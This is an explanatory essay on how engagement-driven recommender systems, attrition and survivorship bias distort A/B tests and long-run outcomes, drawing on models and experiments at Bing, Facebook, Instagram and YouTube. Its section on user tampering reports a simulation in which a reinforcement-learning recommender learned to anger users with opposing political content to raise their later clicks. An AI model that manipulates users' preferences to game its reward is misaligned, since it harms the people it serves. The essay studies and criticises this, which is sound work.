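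However, a return rate is also an average over the people who remain. Suppose that 50 users have a 95% chance of returning each day, another 50 have a 75% chance, and anyone who misses a day never comes back. The overall rate starts at 85%. Ten days later it is 93%, although nobody has become more loyal, because nearly all the less loyal users have gone. Only about a third of the original users are left. Duolingo noted a related problem. Current users had grown to 90% of its daily users, and a single rate for all of them hid large differences between learners.

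### Displays that reveal the loss

To separate departures from arrivals, a company can follow everyone who joined in the same week and plot the share who are still active, which newcomers can't raise. With the invented rates for the feed, 54.7% of people who joined under the old version would remain after 60 days, compared with 51.5% under the new one. But if the two groups joined at different times, a holiday or an advertising campaign might explain part of the difference. Websites that recognise people by cookies, small files in the browser, also mistake someone who deletes them for one user leaving and another joining. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn about unstable cookies in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, and about survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from studying only those who remain.

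In an A/B test, the company can instead divide total activity by the number of users it originally assigned, counting the activity of those who have left as zero. In the example with light and heavy users, this average falls from 6 to 5.5 rather than rising to 7.3. A short test still isn't safe with this average, which is 3.5% higher on day 14 in the feed example. The list of assigned users may also miss light users, since someone with a 5% chance of opening an app on any given day has only about a 51% chance of appearing in a 14-day test. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) reports that extremely light users make up a significant proportion of the audience at many websites.

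Some measures have no sensible value for people who have left. *How to Measure Your App* (2020), which discusses tests at Snapchat, says that a company can usually enter zero for a user's missing activity but not for missing performance data. If someone takes no photos, the number of photos is zero, but the camera's delay is unknown. Satisfaction ratings have the same problem. So do medical trials that measure quality of life, because patients who die have no quality of life to measure. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) describes a common response, which is to estimate the treatment's effect on patients who would survive with or without it.

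Nobody can identify all of those people, but researchers can calculate a range for the effect on them. Suppose the 100 light and heavy users are the control group, and an identical group has lost 25 people because of a change. Researchers recalculate the control group's average twice, once without its 25 lightest users and once without its 25 heaviest. The results are 7.3 and 4.7, while the changed group's average is 7.3. The change therefore raised average visits among people who would have stayed anyway by between 0 and 2.7. The true effect in this example is 0. The method assumes that the change drove some people out but kept nobody who would otherwise have left.

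Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, used this check in an experiment that replaced personalised feeds with random posts for 2 million users of an Indian video platform. Users with a stronger taste for hateful content were more likely to leave, which could have distorted the comparison. The calculated ranges were narrow, so the departures probably had little effect on the main results.

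A company can also count the people who have gone quiet, but a longer inactivity cut-off delays the warning. With Duolingo's 30-day rule, a two-week test would end before anyone who left because of it could count as dormant. On a platform that connects two kinds of users, the company has to count both. In the Wantedly Visit experiment, *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* also tracked whether companies were leaving, in case a change that kept job seekers drove companies away. The experiment assigned recruiters to the two versions at random, so the same job seeker could encounter both, which may have made the difference in departures harder to detect.

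Departures also take time to build up. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes around a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test would measure only a little over a quarter of it.

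## Models of users and systems that change each other

The examples so far took the chance that a user leaves as given. To explain that chance, researchers model what users want, how they decide whether to come back, and what the system learns from them. Nearly all the results are proofs or simulations. They show what would happen if users behaved as the model assumes, and researchers have checked few of those assumptions against real people.

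### Impulse and considered preference

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that platforms make a mistake when they treat engagement as evidence of what users want. A party host might make the same mistake by refilling the bowl for a guest who keeps eating potato chips but hopes somebody will take the bowl away. In their model, the people running the platform want users to be happy but can only observe how long users stay.

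The model gives each user a considered side, which decides whether to open the app and when to stop, and an impulsive side, which sometimes carries on regardless. Three quantities describe the content:

- The value, v, is the average benefit of an item while the considered side is still interested.
- The span, q, is the chance after each item that the considered side wants another.
- The moreishness, p, is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive side into the next one.

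Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. A visit starts with the items the user wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average. The user then wants to stop, but can do so only after an item that doesn't tempt the impulsive side, which adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. This gives

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

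The considered side knows what to expect from a visit and doesn't open the app if the net benefit is negative. Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and that the platform gradually makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0 | User stays away |

A team that tested these changes one at a time would see longer visits after every change except the last, when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

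Longer visits can also be better for users. If the platform leaves moreishness at zero and raises the span from 0.5 to 0.6, items per visit rise from 2 to 2.5 and the net benefit rises from 4 to 5. An observer who sees only visit lengths can't tell which kind of change the platform has made.

Many real changes would raise both v and moreishness, because tempting videos are often more enjoyable too. Suppose that v rises from 3 towards 5 as moreishness rises from 0 towards 1. The net benefit then rises from 4 to 5 by the time moreishness reaches 0.5, and falls after that, reaching zero at a moreishness of about 0.88, when the user watches 9.5 items a visit. A policy of following engagement is therefore right only until moreishness reaches 0.5.

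Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content in only two ways. The most engaging content may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest possible benefit.

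The user in the table quits suddenly, but a population of users can shrink gradually. Suppose that W is spread evenly between 1 and 3 across users, because some people have better things to do than others. At a moreishness of 0.5, the half of users with a W above 2 stay away. The rest now view 3 items a visit instead of 2, but the total per 100 users falls from 200 items to 150. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore treat long sessions combined with falling user numbers as a warning sign. They also suggest inserting breaks into a feed. A break gives the considered side a chance to stop, so if many people leave at that point, the content is probably very moreish.

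Some evidence supports the premise that people use social media more than they would like. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using it were no less happy, and some were happier. Those experiments don't test the model's rule for quitting, which requires users to judge accurately what an average visit is worth. Someone slow to notice that visits had become a waste of time would keep coming for a while, and the platform's gains would last longer than in the model. The model also leaves out habit, since yesterday's visit has no effect on today's temptation.

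### Leaving after one bad recommendation or many

Two other models focus on users leaving. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) introduces "departing bandits". A bandit problem involves choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The second model is in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024).

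| | Departing bandits | Disengagement model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The system's belief about which type of user it is serving | The user's accumulated satisfaction |
| Leaving rule | A user who clicks stays, and a user who doesn't may leave for good | Satisfaction sets the chance of using the app next time, and people who are away come back less readily |
| Best policy | For one type of user, always the same category. For two types, sometimes one category and then the other | Bring satisfaction to a certain level and hold it there, or let it fall while earning as much as possible |

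In the first model, suppose that all users are of one type. They click on a category with probability P, and after failing to click they leave with probability Λ. Each recommendation therefore loses the user with probability Λ(1 − P), and by the lifetime formula the expected number of clicks is

P ÷ [Λ(1 − P)].

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the best policy is always to recommend the category with the highest value of this ratio. For example, users might click on 50% of celebrity news items and leave after 40% of the ones they ignore. They might click on 40% of science news items and leave after 10% of the ones they ignore. Celebrity news would get 0.5 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5) = 2.5 clicks per user, and science news 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6) = 6.7. A system that maximized only the next click would choose celebrity news and get over 60% fewer clicks.

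Short-sightedness can also do almost no harm. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example with two types of reader and two categories, say economics and sport. Every reader leaves the first time they don't click.

| | Type A (40% of readers) | Type B (60% of readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clicking on economics | 50% | 28% |
| Chance of clicking on sport | 40% | 39% |

Sport gets more clicks than economics at first, 39.4% against 36.8%. But type A readers are slightly more likely than others to click on sport, so each click on sport makes it a little more likely that the reader is type A and would prefer economics. The best policy switches to economics around the seventh recommendation. Planning ahead helps very little in this case, because fewer than 4 readers in 1,000 remain after six recommendations. A system that never switched would lose less than 0.00002 clicks per reader, out of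 about 0.65.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that a system can learn a good policy from a stream of new users, and that its average loss per user shrinks towards zero. When there is more than one type of user, the proof covers only two types and two categories, and assumes that every user leaves at the first item they ignore. In their model, as in the simulator that Si and Wei used, a click never causes a user to leave.

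In Calvano and colleagues' model, each item brings in some revenue and raises or lowers the user's satisfaction, and the most profitable item may be the most annoying. The model also includes a measure of friction. With no friction, someone who is away is as likely to use the app next time as an equally satisfied current user. Anyone who leaves when friction is complete never returns.

In one of the paper's examples, users give up on the app if their satisfaction is below a lower threshold, use it 60% of the time if they are between two thresholds, and use it 99% of the time if they are above the upper one. To see what the app should do, suppose that a user starts exactly at the lower threshold, 4 points below the upper one. An item earns 1, plus a point for every point of satisfaction it takes away or minus a point for every point it adds, up to 4 either way. With a discount factor of 0.9,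 the app can expect these totals:

| Policy | No friction | Complete friction |
|---|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible at once | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Keep the user at the lower threshold | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Raise the user to the upper threshold and stay there | 5.9 | 5.2 |

The short-sighted policy earns 5 on the first visit and loses the user. Its total is 22% below the best available without friction, but only 3% below with complete friction. The loss depends heavily on how much reward the app must give up to win the user over. If the upper threshold were 1 point away, and no item could change satisfaction by more than 1, the short-sighted policy would earn 2 with complete friction and the best policy would earn 8.2.

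The best policy in the table depends on friction. The app does best by keeping people moderately satisfied if they return on their own, but by giving up 3 at the start to make them loyal if they leave for good. Calvano and colleagues prove that friction can change the best policy in this way, leaving users more satisfied and the app with less revenue. This tends to happen when people already use the app often, because there is more future revenue to protect.

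These results about the best policy assume a linear trade-off between revenue and satisfaction. They also treat satisfaction as a running total, so a good video last year counts as much as an equally good one this morning. Calvano and colleagues say the model can also use averages or give older experiences less weight. Neither rule for when users leave comes from records of real departures.

### When a minority leaves

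A platform also learns from its users collectively, so each user who leaves changes the data it will learn from next. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), by Hashimoto and co-authors, deals with systems that retrain repeatedly without data on which group each user belongs to.

An invented example shows how retraining can work against a minority. A feed can't tell its users apart, so it shows everyone the same share of documentaries. Of its 1,000 users, 600 want no documentaries and 400 want only documentaries. Each user's error is the square of the gap between the share they want and the share they get. At every retraining, engineers choose the share with the lowest average error, which equals the fraction of remaining users who want documentaries. Before the next retraining, each user leaves with a probability equal to half their error, and nobody joins.

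At first, 40% of the feed is documentaries. The majority's error is 0.4² = 0.16, so 8% of them leave. The minority's error is 0.6² = 0.36, so 18% of them leave. The next version of the feed therefore has fewer documentaries, and the minority likes it less.

| Rounds completed | Minority users | Majority users | Share of documentaries | Minority leaving in next round | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
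| 0 | 400 | 600 | 40% | 18% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 206 | 484 | 30% | 25% | 0.21 |
| 6 | 76 | 439 | 15% | 36% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 9 | 431 | 2% | 48% | 0.02 |

The average error falls by more than 90%, so the engineers would see the system improve with every retraining. If they had kept the original 40% throughout, 55 minority users would remain after ten rounds instead of 9. The feedback loop caused that difference, and the poor initial fit caused the other losses.

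Hashimoto and co-authors take their standard of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off. In the example, that means making half the feed documentaries, so that both groups have an error of 0.25 and lose 12.5% of their members each round. After ten rounds, 105 minority users would remain, but the feed would have only 263 users in total, against 440 under ordinary retraining. Protecting the minority lowers the total here because a single feed has to serve opposite tastes. If the system could tell the groups apart, it could give each group what it wants and lose nobody.

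*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation, much like the example from De Pasquale and colleagues, in which a majority group becomes a minority. The group starts with 504 of the 1,000 users and ends with 8.9% of the platform.

Repeated retraining can also undo attempts to fix the problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that most methods for reducing bias in recommendations have been studied over only one round of training and testing. In simulations with many rounds, some methods that worked at first later failed.

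A platform may also never discover that some of its users have niche tastes. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a platform that offers a user two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Everyone likes popular items fairly well. A small group loves niche items, and everyone else mildly dislikes them. Besbes and colleagues prove that if the group is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by offering two popular items every time, so it never learns who would have loved the niche ones.

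They compare this with a policy that first offers one item of each kind, then switches to popular items once the user's choices suggest no interest in niche items.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in average benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The search reduces engagement only slightly over a long horizon because it is usually brief and users are offered a popular item throughout. But the gain in average benefit depends on the model's assumptions about tastes. If 1% of users love niche items, they are assumed to value each one at 99, compared with 1 for a popular item, and a smaller group would value them even more. Simulations with less artificial tastes also showed large benefits with little loss of engagement. Users in this model can decline what they are offered on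 any visit but never leave for good, so the figures don't measure attrition.

### Recommendations that strengthen a preference

So far, users' tastes have stayed the same while the system adapted to them. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a study from Harvard and Facebook, models users whose tastes drift towards what they see.

The system in their model gives each item a score for each user, based on how well the item's features match the user's past responses. A score of zero means a predicted 50% chance that the user will like the item, and higher scores mean higher chances. The system recommends high-scoring items more often and adjusts the scores after each response.

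Kalimeris and colleagues assume that users always respond a little more strongly than the system predicts. Users are more likely than predicted to like an item with a positive score, and less likely than predicted to like one with a negative score. For a user of medium sensitivity, a score of 0.5 gives a predicted chance of 62%, but the true chance is 79%. The system records more likes than it predicted and raises the score. At a score of 1, the predicted chance is 73% and the true chance is 85%, so the system raises the score again. At a score of 2, the gap has almost closed, with a predicted chance of 88.1% and a true chance of 88.6%.

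The paper proves that if the items are varied enough, the system's estimate of the user's tastes becomes more extreme at every step. The estimate could settle only at complete indifference, and even a slight preference moves it away from there.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The model defines the user's true taste as stronger than whatever the system predicts, so no prediction except indifference can be right. Kalimeris and colleagues borrowed the shape of the drift from models of political opinion and did not measure it in users. The proof also doesn't show how fast tastes change, so a drift that took decades would satisfy the theorem. The paper leaves the speed as an open question.

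In simulations, the researchers made between 0.1% and 1% of items "problematic" and gave users some initial leaning towards them. The chance that the system would recommend these items kept rising, however rare they were. Recommendations reached the problematic items by way of ordinary items that resembled them. The effect was smaller when the system adjusted its scores more slowly.

Facebook also ran a live experiment on its video recommendations. The researchers identified users whose recommendations over a week had included, on average, more than 25% videos with borderline nudity, which the rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. A control group of the same size got the usual recommendations. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this material than the control group, and their overall interactions, such as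 likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

The change was designed to reduce exposure, so the rise in interactions is more informative than the fall in exposure. It suggests that under the usual scores, these users saw more borderline videos than was good even for engagement. But that could happen without any drift in tastes, for example if people clicked on such videos without wanting a feed full of them. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's preferences changed, and the paper doesn't report whether more users stayed. The experiment also covered only people who had already seen a lot of this material, so the gain might not extend to anyone else.

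### Systems that gain by changing what users want

The system in Facebook's model strengthens tastes as a side effect of learning about them. A system that plans ahead can also be rewarded for changing tastes, if the new ones are easier to satisfy. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. They argue that it is possible because a recommendation changes a user's interests, the new interests change later clicks, and the clicks are the reward.

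Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and each right-wing article angers the user enough to raise the click rate on left-wing articles by 2 percentage points. Recommending a right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks now and gains 0.02 clicks on every later left-wing article, so it increases total clicks if more than 15 left-wing recommendations follow. A system that maximized only immediate clicks would never do this, so the incentive to anger the user comes from the longer horizon, which protects users in the departure models.

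Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find such a strategy. Their simulated system made 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own. After training, the system consistently tested left-wing users' tastes in roughly the first quarter of the session, recommended mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and recommended left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on centrists, because it had no way to polarise them. The pattern also appeared with simulated users that were not used in training.

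The strategy got only about as many clicks as a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whatever had worked best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. At least in this simulation, a company could also rule out the polarising strategy without losing many clicks.

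Earlier studies found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised, so the central assumption has some support. However, the size of the effect in the simulation does not come from those studies, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their model of polarisation as greatly simplified. The simulated users also cannot leave. In the example with the left-wing user, showing a right-wing article with 20 recommendations still to come gains 0.4 clicks and loses 0.3, for a net gain of 0.1. If the article also raised the chance that the user left by a little over 1 percentage point, the expected loss of future clicks would cancel that net gain. Attrition can therefore discourage manipulation if the manipulation annoys people.

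One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that the user's original tastes would have produced. The system would then gain nothing by changing those tastes. But people also develop new interests on their own, and Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that such a system would keep offering very little politics to someone who had recently become interested in it.

Some users may stay even though it harms them. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users who act partly from habit, repeating whatever has been rewarding, and partly by planning, working out where an action will lead. In the simulation, brief use of social media has a 50% chance of turning into prolonged use, which has unpleasant after-effects. The recommender gains a point when a user accepts a recommendation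 and loses one when the user refuses.

The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user. When most content was highly addictive for a group, the recommender drove most of that group into addictive behaviour. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform and took up healthier activities, which left the platform with the users it was harming most.

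This is nearly the opposite of the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, where users quit once the app does them more harm than good. The results differ because Kleinberg and colleagues leave the decision to open the app to the user's considered side, while Livella and colleagues let habit influence it. If habit is strong, good retention figures are no evidence that users are benefiting.

Livella and colleagues then added a second recommender, which gained points when users avoided content and lost them when sessions ran long. Addictive behaviour became less common, but many users eventually left altogether. When both recommenders learned from every interaction, more users settled into moderate use, and the researchers report that this version reduced addictive behaviour without sacrificing engagement. The simulation uses no data from real users and leaves out friends and other social reasons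 for opening an app.

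## Experiments on search quality, feeds and notifications

The models above assume some rule for how people respond to a disappointing product. A company can test that response by giving a random group of users a worse product, but few have run such tests for long and published the results. The fullest account comes from a search engine. Facebook and YouTube have also run long tests, but outsiders know about them mainly from leaked documents and what the companies have chosen to disclose.

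### A search engine made worse on purpose

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a test on 2.2 million American users of a commercial search engine, which Sigerson and colleagues identify as Bing. For 47 days in early 2011, about half of these users got their results from an older ranking program. It scored about 3 points lower on a standard measure of relevance, which is higher when the most useful results are near the top.

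Nearly every search returned at least one different result in the top ten, but the top three or five were often the same. Some searches returned much worse results. For "yahoo email", the normal ranking put the page people wanted first. The older ranking started with Yahoo's home page, followed by a how-to article, a Wikipedia entry and a page that looked right but wasn't.

On the first day, the group with the older, worse ranking made over 2% more distinct queries per session than the control group, and the increase then stayed at about 1% through the first two weeks. For example, one person with the normal ranking typed "free credit report" and clicked a government page about free reports. Another, with the older ranking, tried several wordings, ending with "federal free annual credit report", before reaching the same page. The share of queries that led to a click and a stay of more than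 30 seconds fell immediately.

The damage took longer to appear in sessions per user, which rose for about three days and then fell. The fall took nearly two weeks to become statistically significant. So even the measure Bing used as a sign of satisfaction was misleading at first. Song and colleagues attributed the early rise to the extra effort people made to finish their searches. For example, someone who gives up in the morning and tries again at lunchtime adds two sessions to the count.

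The counting method also made the loss appear later. Each day's figure covered all sessions since the start of the test, so it still included the early gains. If sessions were 1% above normal for three days and 0.5% below normal on every later day, the running total would not fall behind the control group's until day 10. In the real test, the running comparison changed more slowly after the first two weeks, which gives no sign that the loss was accelerating.

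Over the whole test, people with the worse ranking used the search engine on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 in the control group. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in 1,000. The drop was 0.3%, which is small for a change that affected nearly every search. This percentage is more informative than the number of days, because the paper rescales its absolute numbers to protect company data.

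Song and colleagues found no higher rate of abandonment. In both groups, users' first and last active days were about 11 days apart on average. The loss they measured therefore came from people searching less often, not from more people leaving. The test could still have missed some departures. Anyone who switched to a competitor after the 47 days would count as having stayed, and deleted cookies would make a small difference in departures harder to detect.

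### The people who got the worst results

Because so many searches kept their top results, the overall averages include many people who hardly noticed the change. Song and colleagues therefore looked for people who had seen very bad results. After the test, they asked human assessors to rate the results for queries that both groups had typed, and picked about 450 queries for which the older ranking's top three results were much worse. They then selected the users who first typed one of these queries after the third week, 5,134 with the worse ranking and 5,287 in the control group.

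For the first three weeks, the two groups behaved alike. Within a few days of the bad results, the people with the worse ranking had about 5% fewer daily sessions than the control group, and the gap later reached up to 20%. Their number of distinct queries rose for about a week as they tried rephrasing their searches, then fell below the control group's.

They also began to use the search engine for different things. Navigational queries, where someone types something like "facebook" to reach a particular website, rose from around 40% of their queries before they got the bad results to 64% by day 40. Clicks per query fell for a week and then recovered, probably because the remaining queries were easier. A team that watched only the click rate might have concluded that the problem had fixed itself. Song and colleagues suggest that people took their harder questions to other search engines,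 though they had no data on what people did elsewhere. If they are right, a company can lose many of a person's searches while that person keeps using its search engine.

These changes are much larger than the 0.3% fall in active days, but they are weaker evidence. The researchers chose the users by what they typed after the worse ranking had been running for three weeks. By then the ranking could already have affected who was still searching and what they searched for, so the two groups may no longer have been a random split. It is reassuring that the groups behaved similarly beforehand and that their sizes differed by 153, which could easily be chance. But the selection leaves out anyone who had given up in the first three weeks. It also leaves out people who typed one of the 450 queries early, who were probably among the heaviest searchers.

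The selected users made up less than 0.5% of everyone in the test. If they normally searched as often as other people, a 20% fall in their sessions would lower the overall average by only about 0.1%. The researchers tried several cut-offs for how bad a query's results had to be, but had space to report only one.

Song and colleagues tested whether seeing more bad results makes people return less often by comparing users who had typed one or two of the bad queries with users who had typed more. The second group made more navigational queries (57% against 49%) and had about 1% fewer sessions per user, but the difference in sessions was not statistically significant. People who search a lot are more likely to run into bad results repeatedly, which could hide a real effect on how often they return.

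The daily figures also leave out missing users, the same problem that distorts rising averages. Song and colleagues calculate daily sessions per user by dividing by the number of users on that day, so a person who stays away all day is not counted. The true fall among the selected users may therefore have been larger than the charts show.

Song and colleagues tried to predict whether a frequent user would have more sessions in the fourth week than in the third. The number of sessions in earlier weeks predicted this no better than a coin toss. A model that also used clicks, session length and the number of searches without a click was right 72% of the time. This suggests that a company can detect trouble sooner from failed searches than from visits. The model covers only people who were active in all four weeks, so it predicts reduced use rather than departure.

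### Facebook's feed without quality signals

The search test damaged results directly, while Facebook's feed test removed some of the quality terms that engineers had added to correct an engagement score. Turning off the terms for clickbait and for pages full of advertisements made the biggest difference.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked 2019 Facebook document for the early rise in impressions (the number of times posts appeared on people's screens) and a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz for the lower activity after two years. They don't say how large the fall in activity was. It could mean that more people left, that people visited less often, or both.

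The comparison could also have changed over the two years. Sigerson and colleagues warn that in many long experiments, what is being tested changes because engineers keep revising the product. If Facebook added better quality signals to the main feed during that time, part of the later gap could come from those additions rather than the slow effect of clickbait. The result would still favour quality signals, but it would be weaker evidence of how a fixed error builds up.

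The early rise in impressions is easier to explain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, another internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality under the company's scoring system. A feed without quality terms would show more of these posts, and people would respond to them.

That correlation may come partly from the ranking itself. Suppose that quality and engagement are unrelated among all the posts a feed could show. If the ranking penalises poor quality, a poor post appears only when its predicted engagement is very high. Among the posts people see, the poor ones will then look unusually engaging. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had enough other evidence to believe the negative relationship was real, at least for some kinds of content. They found it especially strong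 for political and health posts, and for posts that had passed through a long chain of shares.

### Fewer notifications

Notifications are a good place to look for delayed damage, since each one can bring a user back today and make them more likely to ignore the next. In a test lasting more than a year, Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications. Their time on the app fell at first, but by the end of the year it was higher than the control group's. Sigerson and colleagues cite this as one example of an effect changing direction, relying on a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team.

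A company that judged this test after a few weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications. A plausible explanation for the recovery is that people pay more attention to notifications when fewer of them are trivial. The result on time spent doesn't establish this or show whether the change kept more people from leaving.

A related change at Instagram worked without an initial loss. A model trained on click-through rates sends a notification to anyone likely to click on it, including people who would have opened the app anyway. Instagram's engineers replaced it with a model that estimates how much difference the notification makes. Meta (2022) reports that this cut the number of notifications substantially with no decline in engagement. Here the click-through rate had been a poor proxy even in the short run, because it counted visits that the notifications hadn't caused.

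More prompting can also have a lasting benefit. Pinterest spent over a year testing badges, the small markors on an app's icon that tell people something is new. Sigerson and colleagues report that daily active users rose by 7% soon after the test began, but that the gain later shrank to 2.5%. People evidently got used to the badges, but some still came back because of them. A team that used the early figure would have made the right decision but expected nearly three times the lasting benefit.

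### YouTube's changes to ranking

In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos to maximise clicks alone and began to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term, according to a 2021 account by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

The fall in clicks was to be expected, because the system now put less weight on them. The rise in retention is more important, but there is no published figure for its size. YouTube was also growing and changing in many other ways after 2012, so without a comparison group it would be hard to know how much of the rise came from the new reward.

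Staff at other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the actions most valuable for long-term retention tend to be those that take more time, effort or intention, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author. But they had no agreed method for setting the weight of each action. Testing the weights requires many large, long experiments. Estimates from past behaviour are more precise but may be wrong, because people who bookmark posts probably differ from other users in ways that aren't in the data.

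YouTube's second change lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. The holdout group makes this stronger evidence than the account of the 2012 change. The result also shows that watch time, which YouTube had adopted to correct the faults of clicks, could be misleading in a short test too. The figures again come from Goodrow, as quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr.

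The table brings together the five cases in which an early result and a later one pointed in different directions.

| Change | Early result | Later result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse search ranking | Sessions per user up for about three days | Sessions down, significantly so after nearly two weeks | Published experiment |
| Fewer quality signals in Facebook's feed | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years | Leaked document for the early result, journalist's book for the later one |
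| Fewer Facebook notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year | Company's own account |
| Tabloid-style videos lower on YouTube | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group by three months | Executive's recollection |
| Watch time added to clicks on YouTube | Clicks down | Retention up | Executive's recollection |

Only the search test has a description of its methods that outsiders can check, and it also had the shortest delay. In the other cases, the time before the reversal ranges from a few weeks to somewhere between a month and two years, so no single test length would have caught them all. The two results in the last row are for different measures, so that case is not strictly a change of sign. Companies are more likely to talk about a surprising success than an ordinary result, so the table can't show how common such reversals are.

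For more than four months, YouTube tested more varied recommendations on its home page. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and the effect grew over time. A short test would have correctly shown a gain but understated its size.

### Engagement ranking against newest first

Although engagement is an unreliable guide, experiments mostly find that feeds that ignore it keep fewer people. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept some users on a feed ordered mainly by time, newest first. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back, and the differences lasted for months or years.

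Public figures are available for some of these tests, though they measure use and not retention. Cunningham and colleagues collected the following results.

| Platform | Time on the feed | Difference from the normal feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent 3% lower and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent 20% lower on average |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent 10% lower on average |
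| Twitter, from 2016 | Years | About 38% fewer posts viewed per day |

The 2018 figures come from a leaked document, and accounts of it conflict. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes what appears to be the same test, in which a researcher almost entirely turned off the ranking for 0.05% of users. In that account, engagement dropped and people hid 50% more posts, but they spent more time scrolling and Facebook earned more from advertisements. Both accounts report some decline in engagement or use, but they differ on whether total time rose or fell. If revenue did rise while people hid more posts, the test resembled the bug that raised Bing's revenue by making its results worse.

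The 2020 experiments are better documented. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), published in *Science*, covers consenting users of Facebook and Instagram during the American election campaign. Users given a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top, spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. In Twitter's long test, users with a chronological feed similarly saw about 8% more of what the company called marginally abusive posts.

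Even if engagement favours poor content, those increases probably occurred because the normal feeds also ranked by quality terms, at least some of which the time-ordered feeds lost. The experiments therefore compared a complete commercial ranking system with a very simple rule. The results support the view that predicted engagement is useful for choosing posts, since ordering by time takes no account of what a person likes. They don't show whether engagement is good enough on its own. Facebook came closer to testing that when it removed the quality signals. Ranking by engagement can work much better than ordering by time and still leave out something the platform needs to avoid losing users over two years.

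These tests also changed the feed for only a small share of users, while the people writing the posts went on writing for the usual algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which compared Twitter's two kinds of feed at a single point in time, notes as a limitation that if people have learned to write what the algorithm rewards, a chronological feed will also contain more of it. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people might write different posts after a year or so, and none of these comparisons can show whether users would like the new posts better.

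### Turning an algorithm on and turning it off

Most of these tests took people away from a ranking system they had used for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested moving people both onto and off the algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

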